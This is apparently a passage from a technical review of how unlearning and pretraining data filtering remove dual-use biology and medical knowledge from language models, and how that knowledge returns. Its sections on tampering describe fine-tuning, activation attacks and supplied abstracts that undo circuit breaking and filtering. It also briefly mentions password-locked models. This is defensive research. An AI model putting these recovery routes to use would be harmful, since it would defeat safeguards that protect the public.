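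However, the deletion test measured what the models said about an algorithm, and RMU's record shows that a model's answers can reveal little about its weights. Recovery was also uneven between the two closely related algorithms. The Qwen3 reasoning model recovered Dijkstra's in 22.7% of unaided attempts and Prim's in none, while Ministral recovered Prim's in 19.5% and Dijkstra's in 1.6%. Difficulty alone cannot explain this reversal. The models may have favored different alternatives, or unlearning may have been more thorough in some cases than in others.

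Zhao, Luo and colleagues tried to rule out leftover memory using Lee and colleagues' damage-and-repair method, and the same algorithms remained recoverable. But they set α to 0.1, which keeps nine tenths of every original weight. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, protection improved meaningfully only when α was about 0.55 or higher, so a trace could easily have survived. Zhao, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude leftover knowledge. In a revised version from October 2026, which extends the work to 20 algorithms, they changed their description of the procedure from erasing knowledge to suppressing "direct recall."

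The experiment therefore gives an upper estimate of how often these models can derive a missing algorithm without hints in the number of attempts they had. A cleaner test would use models that never saw the algorithm. Marosi and Antal made a similar comparison in chess, between unlearned models and models that had never been taught the material.

### A forgotten language

Models can also lose a capability without any attempt to remove it, when they are trained on something else. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used this to simulate how children adopted abroad forget their first language. They trained speech recognition models with about 109 million parameters on one language, then switched abruptly to another. In the main example, the models learned German first, then French.

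The models soon lost their German. To test this, the team connected the part of the model that processes sound to the original German text predictor, which guesses each next piece of a word. Accuracy fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% the predictor achieved with scrambled input. In French, the models ended up within 0.1 percentage points of models that had learned only French.

The team then trained all the models on German. Those that had learned German before reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer training steps than the French-only models. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so most of the advantage came from having learned German specifically, rather than just any language before French.

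The trace was mainly in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound. These four layers respond to acoustic patterns more basic than individual speech sounds. When Plantinga and colleagues swapped them between the German-then-French and French-only models, the advantage shrank. On average across the language pairs, the trace was largest after a moderate amount of training in the first language and slowly shrank with more.

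The study used small speech models and did not test grammar or factual knowledge, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. It does show that a lasting trace can be weak, since the speech models still needed German data and about 86% as many steps as a model learning German for the first time. An RMU model, by contrast, regained 92% of its lost score from text that did not contain the answers. A slight head start in learning from German recordings would help reinforcement learning very little, because a model that cannot yet recognize German produces almost no correct transcriptions to reward.

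## Deep Ignorance: 6.9-billion-parameter models trained without dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dual-use biology, rather than removing the capability after training. Dual-use biology serves medicine and vaccine research but could also help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with the same design and settings, some on a complete corpus and some on filtered versions of it, so that differences between the models come from the missing text. They released the models and paper in August 2025 and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

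### The corpus with and without the biology

Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, in a phase called annealing, were half web pages and half more specialized text, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and practice questions. The team chose this mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's biology score, which gave the filter more to remove.

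The filter has two stages, the blocklist and the classifier described earlier. The strong filter uses only the blocklist, and it removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The weak filter treats the first phase the same way, but in the annealing phase it keeps flagged documents that the classifier classifies as harmless, so it removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase. The two filtered models therefore differ only in the last eleventh of their training. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models were trained twice on a small part of the remaining text.

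The blocklist, which includes terms such as "bioinformatics", discards a lot of harmless text. In a test that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged to the forget domain. The team preferred removing too much text to missing documents from that domain.

Applying both filtering stages to the whole corpus added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training. About half of that was for generating the classifier's training examples, and running the filter took about a quarter of a percent. The strong filter needs even less computation, because searching documents for listed terms does not require a neural network.

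### Why the longest answer is often right

O'Brien and colleagues measured biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each. Random guessing scores 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, probably because question writers add detail to make the correct option indisputable and spend less effort on the wrong ones. For example, someone who has never baked could guess why bread dough rises if the options were "heat," "salt," "water" and "yeast ferments sugars and releases carbon dioxide, which the dough traps."

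To find questions with such giveaways, the team showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 50–55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The team removed these 405, leaving a stricter multiple-choice test of 868 questions.

The answer options probably still contain some clues. Judging from the published figures, the best of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, chose correctly on 291 of the 868 remaining questions (33.5%) when shown only the options. A model could therefore score in the mid-thirties on the stricter test largely from the wording of the options.

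The second test, called a cloze test, never shows the model the options together. It presents the question with one possible answer at a time and measures how probable the model finds that answer:

s(a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂, … are the n tokens of answer a. The answer with the highest s counts as the model's choice. Without the division by n, longer answers would usually score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The model cannot compare the options or eliminate the odd one out. The team dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with the option "all of the above", leaving 1,076.

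### What the filtered models knew

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, both filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice test, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Part of that may be skill at spotting giveaways, but some could be real but weak knowledge that doesn't show up on the cloze test, which is harder. Even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much stronger model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the stricter multiple-choice test but only 46.3% on the cloze test.

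The team describes the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average score comes mostly from a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The team also tested high-school and college biology separately.

Unfamiliarity with the question format does not explain the gap between the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one. Because the filter might also have removed practice with biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the stricter test, so the gap between them remained.

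A more serious limitation is that even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of dual-use biology. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio, then used the remaining budget for filtered versions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the same test. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so filtering had little learning to prevent. A larger model with more training might infer more of the missing material from related subjects, and some developers doubt that filtering works as well for such models.

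WMDP-Bio also measures factual knowledge, not practical help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real assistance may also depend on interpreting images and using tools. A model with a high score could be of little use in a laboratory, while someone who can look up the facts could still get help from a model that lacks many of them.

### Up to 10,000 steps of further training

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, sometimes adding latent adversarial training, which trains the model to suppress the knowledge while another procedure disturbs its activations to bring the knowledge out. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test.

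Filtering and circuit breaking gave different results once O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on research papers about dual-use biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the circuit-broken model's score returned to the unfiltered baseline after a small amount of training. Every filtered model also improved, but its score was still noticeably below that baseline at the end.

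The paper plots these scores but does not state the final values. O'Brien, the lead author, describes them as still well below the baseline. If the baseline means the unfiltered model's original scores, the filtered models gained less than about 9 points on the stricter multiple-choice test and less than about 12 on the cloze test. Gains near those limits would restore most of what the filter had removed. The team therefore calls its models tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

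The training papers came from the collection that supplied the benchmark's questions, which made this a demanding test. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on the filtered-out documents that the classifier rated most relevant. This raised scores less than training on an equal amount of text from the research papers. However, because the papers and questions overlap, some of the improvement from the papers may reflect specific answers in the training text rather than a broader recovery of the subject.

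Training on harmless text gave the clearest evidence that filtering differs from suppression. When the team trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Łucki and colleagues had restored most of an RMU model's lost score in a similar way. But the filtered models' biology scores did not change, so they apparently had no large store of hidden knowledge, though they could have had traces too weak for the tests to detect.

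Filtering did worse against one attack that changed the model's activations directly. The attack was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but failed on the cloze test, and the team suspects it improved test-taking rather than recall. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted the attack better than filtering did on multiple choice, and adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also helped. Against further training on the research papers, however, the combination was at most slightly better than filtering alone.

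Filtering looks much less durable by other measures. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on text with medicine filtered out, then measured how well the models predicted medical papers. The filtered models matched an unfiltered model after further training on only about 100,000 tokens of such papers. This threshold differs from a test score because a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning many of the facts tested on an exam.

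Further training also closed about half of the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between predictions about viral proteins and laboratory measurements was initially 0.116 lower for a filtered model than for an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 0.063, and restoring the withheld data before fine-tuning left no measurable gap. These models learn from amino acid sequences rather than text, so the result is only loosely comparable to those for text models.

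O'Brien and colleagues say 300 million tokens is not a very large amount of training, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. But nobody has established how the effort of collecting such data relates to its effect on a model. Marosi and Antal found that withheld skills return with little data, and with less as models improve, so the amount measured on one model may not hold for a better one.

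### With the paper in front of them

A filtered model that lacks the facts to answer a question can still extract the answer from a technical passage in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

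Adding circuit breaking mostly blocked this, because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. But every defense failed when the team combined further training with access to the abstracts, since the training could undo the circuit breaking and the abstracts could supply the information the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model might add little. This is less reassuring when the reader cannot understand the passage and the model can explain it. A developer that keeps control of its model could make use of the same ability by training the model without dual-use knowledge and giving it access to a specialist database only when it is working for trusted users.

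### Training on false biology

The team tested whether adding false information would make a filtered model even harder to retrain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two kinds of false documents by altering research papers. One kind replaced technical details with plausible mistakes that a non-expert would miss. The other replaced most of the content with garbled high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the training data for the annealing phase of strongly filtered models.

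The false documents slightly slowed the rise in multiple-choice scores during later training on real papers. They brought no benefit on the other tests, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that seeing biology-like text helped the models exploit giveaways in the questions. They also think that altering each document separately failed to build a coherent set of false beliefs. Because a filtered model's score can rise after training that supplied almost no true information about the subject, a higher WMDP-Bio score alone does not show that the model has recovered knowledge.

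Glarou and Jaggi had more success by using some of the removed medical documents as negative examples. While pretraining on the filtered corpus, they periodically applied gradient ascent to these documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model then had to be trained on about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's predictions, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General performance changed little.

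### The missing reinforcement learning test

No published experiment appears to have applied reinforcement learning to the Deep Ignorance models. O'Brien and colleagues' own training attacks used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict supplied text. They have invited other researchers to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than their results suggest.

Supervised fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers still left the filtered models behind the unfiltered model, and reinforcement learning would give them only tasks and scores. This is a convincing reason to doubt that reinforcement learning could restore arbitrary facts that are absent from the weights, but it doesn't settle whether other capabilities could be restored.

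This argument is much less convincing for facts that a model has partly learned. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that a model already produces occasionally, which may be why it improved recall much more than ordinary training did in Yang and colleagues' trivia experiments. A filtered model with weak traces of such facts could gain something from reinforcement learning that it did not gain from reading.

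The published scores do not measure how often a filtered model would produce a correct answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the right answer to a cloze question and one in 500 to a wrong option of the same length. It gets the question wrong, but if it wrote its own answer 1,000 times, it would be right about once, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Another model might assign the right answer a probability of one in a trillion and also get the question wrong. Distinguishing the two models requires sampling many answers, and O'Brien and colleagues report no pass@k results.

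Another problem with using WMDP-Bio itself as the source of rewards is that shortcuts and lucky guesses would earn the same reward as real knowledge. A filtered model that learned only to choose the longest option would score 46% on the full test, up from its current 40–41% and nearly halfway to the unfiltered model's 52.8%.

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities has mostly involved reasoning benchmarks. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, so neither its results nor those from the reasoning benchmarks show whether a filtered model could rebuild a missing procedure.

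O'Brien and colleagues tested their suspicion that filtering works poorly against general tendencies. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to train into complying with harmful requests, and a few examples in the prompt worked better on it than on the unfiltered model. This is at most indirect evidence about general habits of reasoning, because the test measured willingness to comply rather than use of a scientific method.

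A failed reinforcement learning run on these models would also be hard to interpret. They were not specifically trained to follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so they might not give a usable answer even when they have the relevant knowledge.

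## Filtering medical text token by token

The Deep Ignorance models were all the same size, so they could not show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford addressed that question in January 2026 with models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained each one from scratch on educational web pages and compared filters that drop whole documents with filters that act on individual tokens.

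### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Medicine is used here as a proxy for dangerous biology because even small models can learn enough of it for a filter's effect to show. Existing medical exams can serve as tests, and researchers can publish every detail because knowledge such as the symptoms of measles is harmless.

Rathi and Radford defined medicine to match the exams. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical biochemistry. Much related text therefore stayed in the corpus, as it would if the filtered subject were hazardous. But medicine is much more common than most hazardous subjects. The team's document classifier labeled 18% of the documents as medical, so there was plenty of medical text for the unfiltered models to learn from and for the filters to remove. Filtering might have different effects on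 a rare subject.

### French phrases in English pages

Rathi and Radford explain why they filter tokens with the example of GPT-2, which picked up French from English pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues that introduced GPT-2, gives examples of the French in its training set of about 8 million web pages. On one page, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" finds the French "parfum" somewhat better. Another page gives a French patent notice and its English translation. Each passage puts the French beside its English meaning, but a classifier that scores the whole page treats it as an English article about something else.

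Medical text is similarly scattered across documents. By the team's labels, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so had a few medical tokens in text about something else. Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text, because only about half the tokens in documents classified as medical were medical.

### Skipping a token or hiding it

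Rathi and Radford tried two ways of removing only the medical words from text such as "The goalkeeper took ibuprofen for the swelling and played the second half."

The first, loss masking, leaves the text as it is but never trains the model to predict the medical tokens. If K is the set of tokens that the classifier considers harmless, the training loss becomes

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t in K.

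The model isn't trained to produce "ibuprofen," but the word stays in its input, and the model can use it to predict what comes next. From enough such sentences, it could learn that people who take ibuprofen often carry on with what they were doing.

The second method, token removal, closes this gap by also replacing each medical token with a neutral marker. The model now gets a sentence in which the goalkeeper did something and played the second half. It still learns about football, and the marker shows that a word is missing but not which one.

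### A 7,000-fold slowdown

To compare the filters, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one does. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and found that the loss on medical text falls with training compute C roughly as a power law, L ∝ C^(−α). From this curve, they could read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss as a filtered model trained with compute C_f. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

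slowdown = C_f / C_b

The largest model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. For document filtering, the fraction is about 1/30. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. On that assumption, the 1.8-billion-parameter token-removal model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model does about as well as one with about 330 million.

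These ratios are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each doubling of compute lowered the medical loss by 5%, a 30-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 1.3 times as high, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss about 1.9 times as high.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training it takes to restore the skill. It compares two models at the end of pretraining, before anyone has tried to teach the filtered one medicine. Anyone who did would start with a model that has 1.8 billion parameters, not 22 million, and that has already learned English, chemistry and most of biology, all of which help it learn from a medical paper. Rathi and Radford measured restoration separately and found that it took little training.

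The slowdown grew with model size, because extra compute improved the unfiltered models' medical predictions faster than the filtered models'. Other teams have found the same pattern. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compared how well models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters predicted the effects of mutations. As size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, which were missing from their training data, but 99% as much on other proteins.

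The size of the slowdown depends on how much a model can learn about the topic from the remaining text. Roland and colleagues use a closely related measure, the compute ratio, which is the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the filtered model's loss. In one experiment, they filtered topics out of a collection of children's stories. A small model trained without the stories about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on that topic, equivalent to a slowdown of about 1.5-fold. It had evidently learned most of what it needed from the other stories. The 7,000-fold slowdown in medicine therefore doesn't predict the slowdown for subjects that have more in common with the remaining text.

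### A cold as a lack of heat

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models on medical questions. They first trained the models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on other subjects, to teach them the format. This raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%. The filtered models still scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. They also scored close to chance on a cloze test, so unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format is an unlikely explanation.

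Token filtering lowered scores on MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU more than document filtering did, while models trained with either method scored equally well on the subjects they were meant to keep. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects less related to medicine.

The team then trained the largest models to chat and asked them consumer health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response was correct, relevant and coherent. Token filtering made correct responses up to 20 times less frequent, and relevant and coherent ones about three times less frequent. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

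Some answers show what the models used in place of medical knowledge. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, because it had learned the word from texts about temperature. The loss-masking model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, a generic answer that would fit many questions about teenagers. It is hard to tell from one response whether such a model has any trace of the right answer.

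Even the correct responses are poor evidence of a trace. The judge marked a response correct if its statements were true, whether or not they answered the question, so the published rate is not a success rate that reinforcement learning could start from. A checker that looked only for the correct yes or no would instead have rewarded bad advice. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the token-removal model said yes, as the unfiltered model did, but then recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lungs out of the sun. Rathi and Radford did not sample many answers per question or try reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how often a filtered model gives a sound medical answer.

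### When the labels are wrong

To produce training labels for the token filter, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They had language models describe the autoencoder's features and select the roughly 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter."

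Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the team trained a far smaller classifier to imitate the labels. It combines a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. The final classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens.

To see how much such errors matter, the team flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If it is right with probability a and a fraction r of its labels are flipped, the new error rate is

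1 − a(1 − r) − (1 − a)r.

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, this gives about 19%. The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. In models with up to 521 million parameters, the first additional errors greatly reduced the slowdown, and further errors mattered less and less. More accurate classifiers also made better filters.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold until it removes nearly all medical text, along with much harmless text. The models then do worse on everything, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models came closer to combining weak medical knowledge with good general knowledge. They reason that a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text. This approach requires more pretraining and works only if the classifier scores dangerous text at least somewhat higher than the rest.

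Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse token filters than those trained on token labels. A token classifier trained on a much weaker classifier's labels could outperform that weaker classifier, but a document classifier trained the same way could not.

Random flips probably weaken filtering less than a real filter's mistakes would, because a real filter may miss every text of one kind, such as forum posts that use no technical terms. Roland and colleagues tested a related problem, in which only part of the training data had labels. Filtering then removed capabilities far less effectively than their own method, which steers what a model learns about each labeled subject into a separate module that the developer can switch off.

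Errors also matter more early in training. When Rathi and Radford left the filter off for the first 40% of pretraining, filtering became roughly ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the final phase would therefore lose most of the benefit. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in this, since a developer could filter from the start and later train a separate version for trusted users on the missing material.

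### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions rather than answer them with nonsense. Filtering might make this harder, because a model trained without text on a subject may not recognize questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests.

On new health questions, the token-removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

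Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it was not, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. As evidence, they found that small filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as unfiltered ones, but that token filtering made them much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical requests, but would struggle to make it refuse requests about only one branch of medicine.

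### The cost of getting back to baseline

To measure how much training restoration required, the team trained the filtered models on medical research papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations.

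At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the least text to return to the baseline. Document filtering required 1.5 times as much, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. The RMU model started with a loss about three times that of the token-removal model, but most of the difference disappeared within a few training steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. The initial loss was therefore a misleading guide to which model was harder to restore.

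The slowdown was also a poor guide to how much text it would take to reverse the filtering. Token removal had a slowdown more than 200 times that of document filtering, but reversing token removal took only about nine times as much text.

All of these amounts are small compared with pretraining. Marosi and Antal put the recovery training in Rathi and Radford's experiments at less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, a share that fell as the models grew. A larger filtered model lags further behind its unfiltered counterpart in medicine, but catching up takes a smaller fraction of its original training. The share needed to reverse RMU fell faster than the share for any filter, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning widened with size. Marosi and Antal derive both the larger lag and the smaller fraction for filtered models from the progress a model makes on the rest of its training data.

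Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical comparison independently, using about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. Their results, with the last column calculated from that ratio, show that a falling share need not mean a falling amount:

| Model size (parameters) | Medical tokens to undo document filtering | Medical tokens to undo token removal | Token removal, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
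| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 0.007% |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 0.004% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 0.002% |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 0.001% |

The number of tokens needed to undo token removal rose by almost half while pretraining grew about ninefold, so the number needed as a share of pretraining fell to roughly a sixth of its earlier value. Part of the rise at the largest model size probably comes from a stricter filter, because Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of tokens there instead of 15%. In their models, token removal took 1.3 to 2.2 times as much training to undo as document filtering, a much smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford found at 1.8 billion parameters. Both studies found token removal harder to undo, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for RMU are not directly comparable, because they applied it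 to a model whose pretraining data had already been filtered.

The trend was reversed in the protein study, where larger models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover their predictions of viral sequences. Every model in that study had the same pretraining budget, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's larger models were pretrained on more tokens. The larger protein models learned more from each step of further training, but not enough to make up for the wider gap they had to close. Whether a larger filtered model is easier to restore therefore depends on how much more text it was pretrained on, as well as on its size.

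All these restoration tests supplied data on the missing subject, and relearning a subject from little text doesn't imply that reinforcement learning would need few attempts. A model that mistakes a cold for a kind of weather could learn what it is from a few pages of a textbook, but with reinforcement learning it might make a great many guesses before one earned a reward.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the first trend may not last. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples found with a search tool. Filtering would then become less effective beyond some model size. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters to test this.

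## Chess, capitals and Rust: what happens when withheld examples return

When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, their larger models fell further behind in medicine but needed a smaller share of their pretraining to catch up. In November 2026, Marosi and Antal, of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, proposed one explanation for both trends. They withheld the training examples for individual skills from models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured how far each skill fell behind. Then they returned the examples and counted how much text the models needed to learn each skill. The skills were all harmless and came from chess, the board game Othello, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, sequences of nested brackets, and ordinary web text.

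### Text that a model reads but does not learn to predict

Most of the experiments use target thinning, which works like Rathi and Radford's loss masking. The model reads all the text but isn't trained to predict most of the tokens that belong to one skill. In chess, the skill is answering a check, an attack on the king that the player must deal with at once. Suppose White gives check, Black moves the king to safety and White then castles. If thinning removes this example, the model still reads all three moves and is trained to predict White's, but it isn't trained to predict Black's reply. The retained fraction, f, is the share of such replies that the model is trained to predict. It is 1 for a fully taught model and 0 for a never-taught model.

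Marosi and Antal measured the skill by dividing the probability that a model gives to legal escapes by the total probability it gives to legal escapes and moves that leave the king under attack. If the model gives 60% to legal escapes and 20% to moves that leave the king under attack, its competence is 60/80, or 75%.

Models that train longer usually get better at everything, so the comparison has to hold general progress constant. Marosi and Antal did this by comparing models with the same background loss, which is the prediction error on new text outside the withheld examples. This measure worked well across 21 skills, since fully taught models of different sizes had almost the same competence when their background loss was equal.

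Models trained with 10% of the replies to check reached a given competence only after their background loss had fallen by a further 0.29 to 0.49 nats (natural-log units). The delay was almost the same for models with 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing the same number of random examples caused no delay. Removing whole games that contain a check, as a document filter would, caused 78–87% as much delay as removing individual replies to check until the same share remained.

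### How much the rest of the corpus teaches

To predict the size of the effect, Marosi and Antal assumed that a model combines what it learns from the skill's own examples with what it learns from everything else. Let O(f) be the odds of a legal escape, meaning its probability divided by that of an unsafe move. At a given background loss,

O(f) = f · O(1) + (1 − f) · O(0).

Corpus support, τ, compares the never-taught model's odds with the odds that the skill's own examples add:

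τ = O(0) / (O(1) − O(0))

Combining the two equations gives O(f)/O(1) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ), so thinning changes the logarithm of the odds by

ln[(f + τ)/(1 + τ)].

In one position, the fully taught model gives a legal escape a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1. A second model has kept a tenth of the examples, so f = 0.1. Early in training, τ is about 0.15, and the formula gives ln(0.25/1.15) ≈ −1.53. The second model's odds are therefore 22% of the fully taught model's, or about 2 to 1, which is a 66% chance. Later, τ is about 0.015. If the fully taught model still gave a 90% chance, the formula would give ln(0.115/1.015) ≈ −2.18, and the second model's chance would be only about 50%.

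Those values of τ are close to those Marosi and Antal measured in chess, where support fell from about 0.15 to 0.015 as background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats. Over this range, never-taught models' overall odds of a legal escape grew by half, while those of fully taught models grew fivefold. The thinned models' deficit therefore widened even though they improved.

The formula describes a single position. Competence across all positions combined changes only 55–67% as much, because a change in the odds barely affects positions where the model is already almost certain. With this correction, the formula predicted an average drop of 1.03 in log odds for small chess models with f = 0.1, and the measured drop was 1.07.

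In two cases the formula worked without being adjusted to fit the thinned models' results. In chess, its typical error was 0.04 in log odds for models with 9.7 million parameters and 0.09 for models with 64 million. It also predicted how well 7-billion-parameter models recalled countries' capitals, with an error of 0.14. That is less than half the difference between two sets of models that differed only in their random seed, although this test covered only one retained fraction, 30%.

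The unadjusted formula did worse on six other skills. Its errors were between 0.26 and 0.80 for five of them and 1.7 for the sixth, closing brackets. Fitting two parameters to the data reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42. For the three skills that models lacked entirely if never taught them, thinning did more damage than the formula predicted.

Even in chess, the formula's success is slightly puzzling. The derivation gives each position its own τ, but Marosi and Antal got the small errors above by using one value for all positions. With separate values, the errors rose to 0.20 and 0.32. Estimates for single positions may be noisy, but it is safer to use the formula to summarize the chess results than to explain what happens inside a model.

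### Good moves without the rule

Target thinning leaves replies to check in the training text, so a model might still learn from reading them. The chess models trained only on games without checks never saw such replies. Yet when choosing among the legal replies to a check, they ranked the player's actual move highest almost as often as fully taught models did. Picking a legal reply at random would have matched the player's move 29% of the time.

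These models were responding to the position, not just favoring common moves. Marosi and Antal found pairs of boards where only one of two moves is legal on the first board and only the other is legal on the second. A model that always preferred the same move would never get both boards right. The smallest model trained without checks got both right for 65% of pairs and the largest for 78%, compared with 93–97% for fully taught models.

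They lacked the rule that a player in check must get out of it. They put only 45–52% of their probability on legal replies to check, compared with 85–91% for fully taught models. A never-taught model from the thinning experiments had the same gap, putting 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check.

Once training included the withheld replies, this model learned the rule quickly. After the first million tokens, 0.9% of what a new model needs to learn the skill, it had moved a third of its probability away from moves that ignore the check. Its ranking of the legal replies stayed the same, so it had apparently already learned from the rest of the game how to choose among them.

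The result was more extreme for the molecular notation, in which a pair of matching digits marks where a ring of atoms opens and closes. A model that had never learned to predict the closing digit gave the right one an average probability of 0.04%. This rose to 36% two updates after the examples returned, and to 60% after 12. A test that sampled a few answers before the examples returned would probably have found no sign of the skill.

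Examples of one part of a skill did not always restore the rest. Marosi and Antal trained a small chess model on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which cannot be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The probability of a legal reply to a knight check rose from 57% to 90%. The probability of a legal reply when blocking was the only option fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, as it also did after training on ordinary moves. Examples of blocking raised it to 89%. In password-locked models, by contrast, examples from one branch of mathematics restored the others. This difference is what one would expect if the chess model was really missing part of the skill, though Marosi and Antal ran each version only once.

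### What it costs to learn the skill later

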